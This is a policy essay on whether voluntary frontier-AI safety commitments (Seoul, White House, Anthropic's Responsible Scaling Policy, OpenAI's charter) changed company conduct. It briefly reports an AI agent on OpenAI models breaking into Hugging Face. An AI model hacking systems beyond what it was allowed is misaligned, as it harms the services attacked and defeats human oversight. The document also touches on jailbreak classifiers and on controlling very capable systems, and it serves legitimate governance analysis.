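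OpenAI and Anthropic were already doing what they committed to. Google DeepMind published tests of self-copying in 2024, but its researchers had proposed such tests in May 2023, two months before the signing. Microsoft and Meta made the same promise, but Transformer reported a year later that neither appeared to test for self-copying. Meta replied that it tested its models for autonomous hacking, which could be a first step towards self-copying. There is no evidence that the promise changed the behaviour of any company that was not already testing for self-copying or planning to.

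The indicator on sharing information with governments, by contrast, covers a new practice. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point. In August 2024 both signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their new models before and after release. The institute did not exist when companies made the promise in July 2023, so no company could already have been doing this.

But a new practice that follows a promise may have another cause. All 16 companies had promised to work towards sharing information with governments, and 14 of them published no agreement of this kind. Four developers had already made a similar promise at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, when they agreed to let the British government test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had not given that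 access by late April 2024.

The administration that obtained the promises also created the American institute, and it would probably have asked for access even without the 2023 promises. Those promises may have made refusing more awkward. I would guess that having a body with the staff to test models mattered more, but no published document settles this.

### The Seoul commitments

On May 21, 2024, at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted together, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more had joined by the following February. The text, which is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is more demanding than the White House list. Each company promised to publish a frontier safety policy for severe risks, and this policy had to cover:

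- the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards;
- how the company would keep risks below those thresholds;
- what it would do if a model reached one.

Companies promised, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The deadline was the next summit in the series, which took place in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025.

Much of this also recorded existing conduct. The signatories repeated almost the whole White House list as "current best practices". The new part also had precedents. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that the commitments drew on policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. DeepMind had published its policy only four days before the summit, so it may have hurried to have it ready.

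The table shows what the 20 signatories had published by December 2025. It combines the publication dates with two lists kept by METR, *Frontier AI Safety Policies* and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, since updated).

| Safety policy | First 16 signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | |
| Published between the summit and the deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver | Magic |
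| Draft by the deadline, final version in August 2025 | xAI | |
| Published after the deadline | | Nvidia |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung | |
| Nothing published | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Nine of the first 16 signatories therefore met the deadline, and xAI partly met it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise counts eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, as having broken the promise to publish.

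The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors technology companies, applied a stricter standard and found worse results. Ten of the first 16 companies had not fully kept the promise, including Meta and xAI, which had both published something. The group gave six companies an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

The timing is the best evidence that the Seoul promise had an effect. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published safety policies in the eight days before the Paris summit opened. These companies are based in three countries and have different businesses, and no rival product or accident explains the shared timing. Without the deadline, some would surely have published later and a few perhaps never, which meets the definition of influence, at least for the act of publishing.

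It is harder to say whether the policies changed how anyone builds AI. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 of the policies on 65 criteria and gave low marks. They found the commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions or check whether it had kept its word. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since industries such as aviation have had decades to learn how to manage risk.

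### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and described it as its most capable model yet. Google did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model. Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had promised such reporting to the White House, under a G7 code of conduct, and at Seoul.

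Google first said that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". On April 3 its head of product for Gemini said the release was "experimental", although Google had already opened the model to all its free users. A short model card followed on April 16, 22 days after the release. TIME reported that on April 28 Google added 17 pages of test results, which showed significant but not yet dangerous gains in areas such as hacking. The added pages mentioned outside testers without naming them.

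On August 29 the campaign group PauseAI published a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust". They wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name the governments and other outsiders that tested each model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

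Google rejected the charge. It had told Fortune in April that any suggestion it had reneged was "inaccurate". In August it said it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute (the renamed AI Safety Institute). It also told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's release.

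The case against Google depends on which commitment one reads. The White House commitment requires a report on each significant release but sets no date for it, so Google can argue that a report three weeks late still counts. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* relies on two clauses of the Seoul commitments. Under the first, companies assess risks before deployment and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google says it tested beforehand, and "as appropriate" gives it wide discretion.

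PauseAI has a stronger case on the other clause, which commits companies to explain how, if at all, governments are involved in assessing their models. Reporters asked Google about this in April, and it gave no direct answer until August. Even if Google technically kept its promises, it defeated their purpose, because a safety report is of little use to people who have already used the model for weeks.

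Google had done better before it signed at Seoul. When it launched the first Gemini models in December 2023, it published a technical report the same day. Its conduct on this point therefore got worse after the promise, and it was not alone:

- OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days late.
- OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model".
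- xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without one.

Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute blamed late publication on growing pressure to be first. The Trump administration had also made clear that it wanted lighter regulation, so a company that published late had less to fear from the US government.

The promise gave critics something to quote. After avoiding the question for more than four months, Google named the UK institute as a tester only when the parliamentarians' letter was about to appear. The promise and the letter together probably led to this small, late disclosure.

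### When the promises became law

The European Union's AI Act turned some of these promises into legal duties. EU governments gave the act its final approval on May 21, 2024, the day the Seoul commitments came out, so the duty to control serious risks from the most advanced models cannot have come from Seoul, though the form of that duty may have. A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can show compliance, and its second draft had signatories adopt a "Safety and Security Framework" and give it to the EU's AI Office. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) cites this as a sign that regulators might absorb the companies' own policies.

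Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign it. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines.

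Mistral never published the policy it promised at Seoul, even though the deadline was a summit in its home city. It signed the European code, which requires such a policy, once a law backed the code, so it seems to have needed the law. Meta was willing to act on a voluntary promise as long as nobody could enforce it. It published a policy for Seoul but refused to sign the code.

California acted first in the United States, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The law's main provisions took effect on January 1, 2026, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the legal text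 METR quotes. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release, which removes the ambiguity Google relied on.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois followed in July 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

These laws are the strongest argument that the voluntary promises mattered. Singer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose the evidence so that government can check it. Legislators could hardly have chosen that approach if no company had yet written a safety framework. As with the NIH guidelines after Asilomar, government gave force to rules first written by the people they were meant to restrain.

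The laws can also be read as recording an existing trend. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them, and Anthropic endorsed the result. Companies that already had safety frameworks could accept a duty to have one. For them, the law's main effect is probably to make it harder to abandon or ignore a framework quietly, which Google's experience suggests has some value.

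In July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53, the narrower law, did not cover this serious incident, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, considers the gap a mistake.

Legal duties also make the influence of the earlier promises harder to measure. A framework that a large developer publishes or follows in 2026 may have nothing to do with the Seoul commitments, because California requires it. Even the policies of February 2025 are imperfect evidence, since companies could already read the draft European code and may have been preparing for it. The deadline explains why they published that week, but some might have written a similar policy for the European code within the year.

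Audits in Illinois may eventually provide better evidence of how companies behave. From January 1, 2028, the largest developers there must pay for annual independent audits of whether they follow their own frameworks, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The auditors will send full reports to the state and the public will see redacted summaries, so outsiders will no longer have to rely only on what a company chooses to disclose.

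## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the policies that followed it

Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023, eight months before companies promised at Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety policies. It promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. No law required this. Anthropic says the policy changed its own conduct and that of its rivals. In February 2026, the company withdrew most of the promise to stop.

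### How the 2023 policy worked

Six weeks after the policy came out, Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, explained the problem behind it. More computing power reliably makes models better in general, but nobody can predict when a model will gain a particular skill, such as the ability to help make a biological weapon. Anthropic therefore tied its safeguards to the results of tests, in four steps:

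1. It tests its models for dangerous abilities at regular intervals as it uses more computing power to train them.
2. It compares the results with what later versions call a capability threshold, a level of ability at which existing safeguards are no longer enough.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic puts a stricter set of safeguards in place before it deploys that model or trains a more powerful one.
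4. If those safeguards are not ready, it waits until they are.

Anthropic called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It modelled them loosely on biosafety levels, which grade the precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Biosafety levels resemble the containment levels of the 1975 Asilomar conference.

| Level | Models it covered | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Systems with little or no risk, such as a chess program | None of note |
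| ASL-2 | The language models of 2023 | Published model cards, red-teaming by outsiders, strong security |
| ASL-3 | Models of practical use to someone planning a catastrophe with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Security that only a state could defeat, and then with significant effort; a public version that never gives such help, even when experts try to extract it |
| ASL-4 | Models with nearly human autonomy, or that are the world's main source of a serious security threat | Not yet defined, but probably a detailed understanding of the model's inner workings |

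Amodei added that Anthropic had to define ASL-4 rigorously by the time it reached ASL-3.

The original policy stated that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. However, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this exception, which was in a footnote, to let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

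The policy was a formal directive of Anthropic's board, and a designated officer checked compliance. But the company ran the tests, judged the results and could amend the policy.

### The classifiers and the third safety level

In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) assessed whether the policy had worked. Its best example of success was a set of classifiers, AI programs that check users' messages and the model's answers and block content that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic said it had developed them to comply with ASL-3, which it activated in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4.

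Some of the evidence for this predates any success to claim. Amodei told the summit in November 2023 that several teams had needed to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting ASL-3 in time. He was recommending the approach to other companies, so he had a reason to make it sound effective, but his own staff would have known if the statement about hiring was untrue.

The October 2024 entry in Anthropic's public record of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) describes the planned ASL-3 safeguards. They included classifiers that would score an answer while the model was still writing it, slower checks afterwards, and a procedure for responding to new jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Anthropic was therefore building these defences to meet the policy's requirements seven months before it activated them.

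Anthropic's response to inconclusive tests is the most telling evidence. From October 2024, its policy required it to show that a model was still well short of a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic could not show this for Claude Opus 4, so it activated the ASL-3 safeguards even though it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. A company without such a rule could reasonably have released the model without them and waited for clearer results. A very cautious company might have activated them without a rule, but the policy predicts this decision better than commercial interest does.

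Anthropic would probably have built some defence of this kind without the policy. It had published research on biological misuse in July 2023, two months before the policy appeared. In October 2026 Amodei answered a critic, Nathan Calvin, in a long post that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He attributed the strong biological safeguards to worrying results in trials of how much the models help people, and to attempts at misuse that the company had blocked. He did not mention the policy as a reason. The policy may still have led the company to run the trials, but the trial results and blocked attempts would also explain the classifiers without it.

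OpenAI introduced similar safeguards in July 2025, two months after Anthropic. This suggests a common cause, because models from both companies had become good at biology at about the same time. But OpenAI already had its own safety policy, so its decision does not show what a company without one would have done.

Anthropic has also described the burden of its safeguards in two ways. In February 2026, while explaining why it could not promise more, it said it had implemented ASL-3 at "reasonable costs". In October, while listing the company's sacrifices, Amodei called the effects on biologists who use Claude "very painful". He wrote that the classifiers block so much harmless work that biologists joke about them, and that rivals advertise their models as more permissive. Amodei's description is hard to dismiss as publicity, because customers can check whether a model refuses their questions.

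Every witness so far works for the company that wrote the policy. Amodei wrote several drafts himself, proposed the safety levels, and spent 10 to 20% of his time on the project for three months, so he is unlikely to be neutral about whether it mattered. But Anthropic admitted in the same February post that other hopes for the policy had failed, which makes its claims of success somewhat more believable.

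The company also changed the policy to suit its conduct. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define tests for the next safety level before developing models that needed the current one. On May 14, eight days before activating ASL-3, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users. This may be correct, but the change also made the standard easier for Anthropic to meet.

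Without the policy, Anthropic would probably have installed its biological safeguards later and made them less strict. The case that the policy affected security is weaker, because outsiders can observe little of Anthropic's security and the policy's security requirement changed.

### Whether OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied the policy

Anthropic also hoped to start what it calls a race to the top, in which companies adopt one another's safeguards for fear of looking worse. It claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published its framework eight months after Anthropic's. Both companies, like Anthropic, listed dangerous abilities, set levels for them and linked those levels to safeguards. By March 2026, according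 to Williams and Freund, 11 companies besides Anthropic had such frameworks, and many had modelled them on Anthropic's.

These resemblances may instead come from the Alignment Research Center, METR's forerunner. Amodei told the summit that the centre had first suggested responsible scaling policies. It had also tested GPT-4, so OpenAI could have got the idea directly from the centre. The claim of influence therefore fails Skinner's condition that there be no other source.

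The British government may also have prompted these policies. Before the Bletchley summit, it asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, including how they would handle growing capabilities. OpenAI announced on October 26, 2023, that a new team would write a policy on developing models according to their risks. The announcement came five weeks after Anthropic's policy and six days before the summit, so its timing fits either explanation. The approaching Seoul summit explains the timing of Google DeepMind's policy better than Anthropic's policy from the previous September does.

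In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes how other companies might come to imitate its practices. He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Process tracing could test this claim, because recruiters keep notes on why candidates decline, but no such notes are public. Amodei also does not name the Responsible Scaling Policy among the practices that spread this way.

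Anthropic showed that a large developer could publish such a policy and stay in business, which probably made it easier for OpenAI to follow. But the evaluators were promoting the idea and two governments were preparing to ask for such policies at Seoul, so the other companies would probably have written something similar by early 2025 even without Anthropic's example.

### What version 3.0 removed and what replaced it

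On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it for about a year. The table draws mainly on Williams and Freund's comparison.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that are not ready | A pause, subject to the escape clause | No general promise to pause |
| Later safety levels | Requirements for two levels beyond current abilities | Requirements for the next level only |
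| Protecting model weights from hostile states | A requirement for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one requiring a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | One threshold, with a recommendation that companies make a strong argument for safety |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Not covered |
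| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required |

Anthropic promised two kinds of document to replace the lost requirements. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company will grade itself on but does not call binding. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from all its public models and from some that only its staff use. Outside experts must review a report in some circumstances, mainly when it covers a model that can automate AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

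Press reports that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause were slightly too strong. In an appendix, Anthropic commits to delaying a very capable model if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if all its close competitors can show that their own models are safe. Williams and Freund observe that this reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not match them, but now it begins with looser ones and tightens them if rivals do. This matters because laboratories know little about one another's safeguards, and that lack of information now leaves the looser safeguards in place instead of the strict ones.

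Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite.

Anthropic's first reason for the change was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company had complained about this ambiguity before it needed to justify the change, which is an independent reason to believe the explanation. On February 10 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that the judgement was becoming more subjective than it would like, and it abolished that threshold two weeks later.

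Its second reason was that governments had come to care more about competitiveness and federal action on safety had made little progress. Williams and Freund accept this but reply that a company that believes only regulation can solve the problem should campaign harder for it.

Anthropic also argued that no single company could meet the highest requirements alone. It cited as an example the research organisation RAND, which had called its top security standard, SL5, "currently not possible". But the requirement that Anthropic turned into a recommendation corresponds to SL4, one step lower, and the quotation does not show that SL4 was unattainable.

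All three rest on an argument about competition. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* notes that Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum over military uses on the same day. The ultimatum is unlikely to have caused the rewrite, which had been in preparation for a year. That week, Anthropic withdrew one written limit that competition might have made harder to keep, and kept two limits on military use under a direct threat from its government. Keeping the military limits put contracts at risk but did not require the company to stop building models.

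### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, making future agreements between laboratories and governments harder. He also thanks the company for saying so before it acted. Commenters on Karnofsky's LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* make the charge more specific. One recalls Anthropic employees explaining more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company so that it could not give in to temptation later. Another writes that people chose careers on the strength of the policy. A third objects that a company cannot commit itself to a pause if it may change the rule whenever the rule applies.

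Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. In earlier writing, he had recommended escape clauses and presented voluntary commitments as a route to regulation. Amodei had likewise told the 2023 summit that such policies were a prototype for regulation. One commenter pointed out that both men stand to gain financially from Anthropic's growth.

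Anthropic's own documents support both sides. Its summary of the October 2024 version mentions "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", although Anthropic widened the escape clause in that same version. A careful reader of the footnotes could have known that the commitment was conditional, but Anthropic let many people believe otherwise, as Karnofsky has acknowledged.

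Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favourably. They see three options Anthropic had if it reached a threshold without adequate safeguards: pause and fall behind, use the escape clause and argue that its own models added little to the danger, or admit beforehand that it would not pause. They prefer the third and had already thought a pause unlikely, but they worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own policies without publishing anything in return.

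If Anthropic's leaders always thought they could revise the pause, it can't have restrained them much. It could still have affected engineers who believed that a missing safeguard would delay a launch. In 2023, Amodei had advised other companies to create that expectation among their staff.

### The threshold Anthropic reached in November 2026

Anthropic has amended the policy four times since February. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July 8 and the latest version, lists the changes:

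- Version 3.1, in April, clarified the threshold for automated research and stated that Anthropic remained free to pause when the policy did not require it.
- Version 3.2, later that month, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel without a financial stake in the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.
- Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.
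- Version 3.4 revised the research threshold again. It also limited the guaranteed readership of unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance could see them.

The research threshold was the one that soon mattered. Anthropic reaches it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Twice the rate means two years of progress in one, so if abilities would normally grow ninefold in a year, they would have to grow about 81-fold (9 × 9).

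In August the company reported that progress had sped up by a factor of less than two. METR examined the private version of that report, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. One METR researcher, Ajeya Cotra, thought it had, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi).

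On November 10 Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

Under the version in force until February 2026, a model that sped up AI research this dramatically would have required security against theft by states. Without it, Anthropic would have had to pause or use its escape clause. That rule applied to a model's actual abilities, so a forecast might not have been enough to trigger it. Under version 3.4, the consequences are more research on security, fuller logging of AI development, alignment tests and better red-teaming, with outside review of the published results.

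The declaration supports one of Anthropic's arguments for the rewrite. The company had said that attaching a pause to a threshold gave it a reason never to admit reaching one. After removing the pause, it declared that it had reached a threshold in a case that outside experts considered close. But it was selling shares to the public at the time, and leaving out an important risk could have exposed it to lawsuits, so securities law may explain its candour just as well as the new policy does.

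Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks that autumn, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The safety policy did not require the delay.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI had made its own policy conditional in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. Its revised Preparedness Framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that adjusting did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also undertook to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

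The clause attracted attention as a retreat, but Anthropic's footnote had allowed something similar since October 2024. In February 2025 Google DeepMind also wrote that its use of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. If OpenAI and Google learned from Anthropic how to write a safety policy, they may also have learned to include an escape clause. The evaluators are again another possible source, because METR had published suggested wording for such clauses.

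Each clause is reasonable on its own. Withholding a dangerous model does little to make the world safer if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. But when several leading companies have such clauses, one careless release can free all of them from their stricter rules. The company that wants to relax its safeguards also decides whether its rival's safeguards are comparable. OpenAI's version is better than a silent exception in one respect, because a public announcement would leave evidence that OpenAI had used it.

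### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index for July 2026 reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near dangerous thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios. They relied mostly on published policies, research and news reports, along with a survey that five of the companies completed. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI failed. The companies did worst on existential safety, which concerns whether they could keep control of a very capable system.

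The institute is not neutral, since it organised the pause letter and the later call for a ban on superintelligence. Its panel includes Stuart Russell and others who share its fears. A panel less worried about extinction might have given higher marks for the same evidence. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models. The complaint has some merit, because some safeguards make sense only for a model the developer runs itself.

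The finding about pauses depends less on the reviewers' opinions than the grades do, because anyone can compare the old policies with the new. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the finding, at least in that each now makes important safeguards depend on what other companies do.

Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and cited how many now reply to it. Replying takes very little effort, though. Companies that care about their grade might improve their safeguards, or they might just publish more documents for reviewers to count.

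### Promises that a company can rewrite

Anthropic kept the requirement for ASL-3 and met it with a burden it considered reasonable. Two months before activating ASL-3, it dropped the promise to define the next level. It also dropped its commitment to security against states and its general promise to pause before either had delayed a model. Version 3.4 of the policy states that the situation Anthropic feared, in which one developer stops while others go on, "has not yet arisen", so nobody can know whether Anthropic would have kept its promise to pause in that situation.

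A promise that is kept only until it becomes too burdensome can still change conduct in the meantime. For more than two years, people at Anthropic had reason to finish the biological safeguards in time, because an unfinished safeguard might have delayed a model. That pressure worked only if they believed managers would enforce the rule. After one such rule has been dropped, a new one is less likely to have the same effect, which may be why Mowshowitz, in a second post as thezvi, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, advises readers to treat version 3.0 as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

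Anthropic hopes that public goals will exert similar pressure without a penalty. The early results are good but hard to interpret. By April 2 the company had launched the ambitious security projects it had listed in February, so planning must have been well under way when it set the goal. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October it also completed a system for finding jailbreaks, nearly three months early. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who take part in the company's reward scheme. This was harder, and Anthropic was only moderately confident of achieving it. But it had a technical approach in mind from the start, and it might have built the system without a public goal.

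Revision also makes compliance misleading, in much the same way as screening does. A company that controls its own policy can revise its promises every few months, so the clauses that remain are disproportionately ones it has found acceptable. An auditor who checked Anthropic against version 3.4 might find nearly perfect compliance and learn little about how the policy had changed the company's behaviour. Checking it against the 2023 text, which the company can no longer edit, would be more informative.

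The law only partly closes this gap, because California lets large developers change their frameworks if they publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic also wrote a separate framework to comply with the law. Calvin criticises it as weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and says it has no binding rules on models used inside the company. To relax its own policy, Anthropic needs only its board's approval, after consulting its trust, whereas a biologist who found the recombinant DNA guidelines too strict in 1977 had to persuade NIH to relax them.

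## OpenAI's charter and its promise of computing power for safety

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, more than five years before Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy. In one respect the charter went further than Anthropic's promise to pause, because it committed OpenAI to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that shared its values and was close to building artificial general intelligence first. In July 2023 OpenAI also promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling superintelligence. Both promises were public, but nobody outside the company could enforce them.

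### The clause on assisting a rival

In the charter, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. It therefore said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. The company would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

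OpenAI has never announced that a rival met these conditions, and it has kept competing. This could equally mean that the conditions never arose or that OpenAI ignored its promise. To prove a breach, a critic would have to show that a rival had the right values, was ahead of OpenAI, and had a better than 50% chance of building AGI within two years, which nobody knows how to measure. Anthropic is an obvious candidate in late 2026, but OpenAI could answer that it is at least as close to AGI itself. Even if a critic proved all this, the words "typical" and "might" leave OpenAI free to set a different trigger.

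OpenAI would find it just as hard to prove that it had kept the promise. The best evidence would be internal estimates of how close each rival was to AGI, which a company that took the clause seriously would need, but no such estimates are public. OpenAI's founders started it because they distrusted the leading laboratory, and the clause let OpenAI decide whether any later leader deserved more trust.

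The charter had some standing inside the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020), which summarises reporting by the journalist Karen Hao, describes a rule that tied employees' pay to how well they followed the charter. Hao also found that OpenAI's private conduct did not match what it claimed. The pay rule could not make employees follow a clause that only the company's leaders could invoke.

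OpenAI also used the clause to reassure outsiders. In the early 2023 statement that the pause letter quoted, OpenAI listed the clause and the cap on investors' returns among the arrangements that gave the company good incentives.

The clause is missing from a newer list of OpenAI's principles. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote only that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. He promised to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change, but did not mention the clause. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That may be right, but the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with the clause intact.

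Unlike Google, which deleted its ban on weapons work, OpenAI could keep its clause, probably because the clause had never stopped the company from doing anything.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's conduct is easier to compare with another sentence in the charter, which says the company expects that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Ten months after publishing the charter, OpenAI had a language model, GPT-2, that could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) quotes the sentence to explain why the company would withhold the full model, training code and data. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others.

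*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. The version released in February 2019 had 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.Kept back at first, larger versions followed with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, staff watched online forums for signs of misuse, and four outside research groups studied the model's effects.

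OpenAI's decision about GPT-2 matched a forecast in its charter, not a promise. The company's leaders made the decision less than a year after adopting the charter, so their worries about misuse could have produced both. The charter may have made the decision easier to defend to researchers who expected OpenAI to publish everything.

Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports that some critics at the time suspected a publicity stunt, because OpenAI gave selected news outlets a demonstration of a model that it called too risky to release. The press coverage may also have done some harm. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse on public forums and attributed their interest to the coverage, though these people showed little technical skill and the discussion had declined by May.

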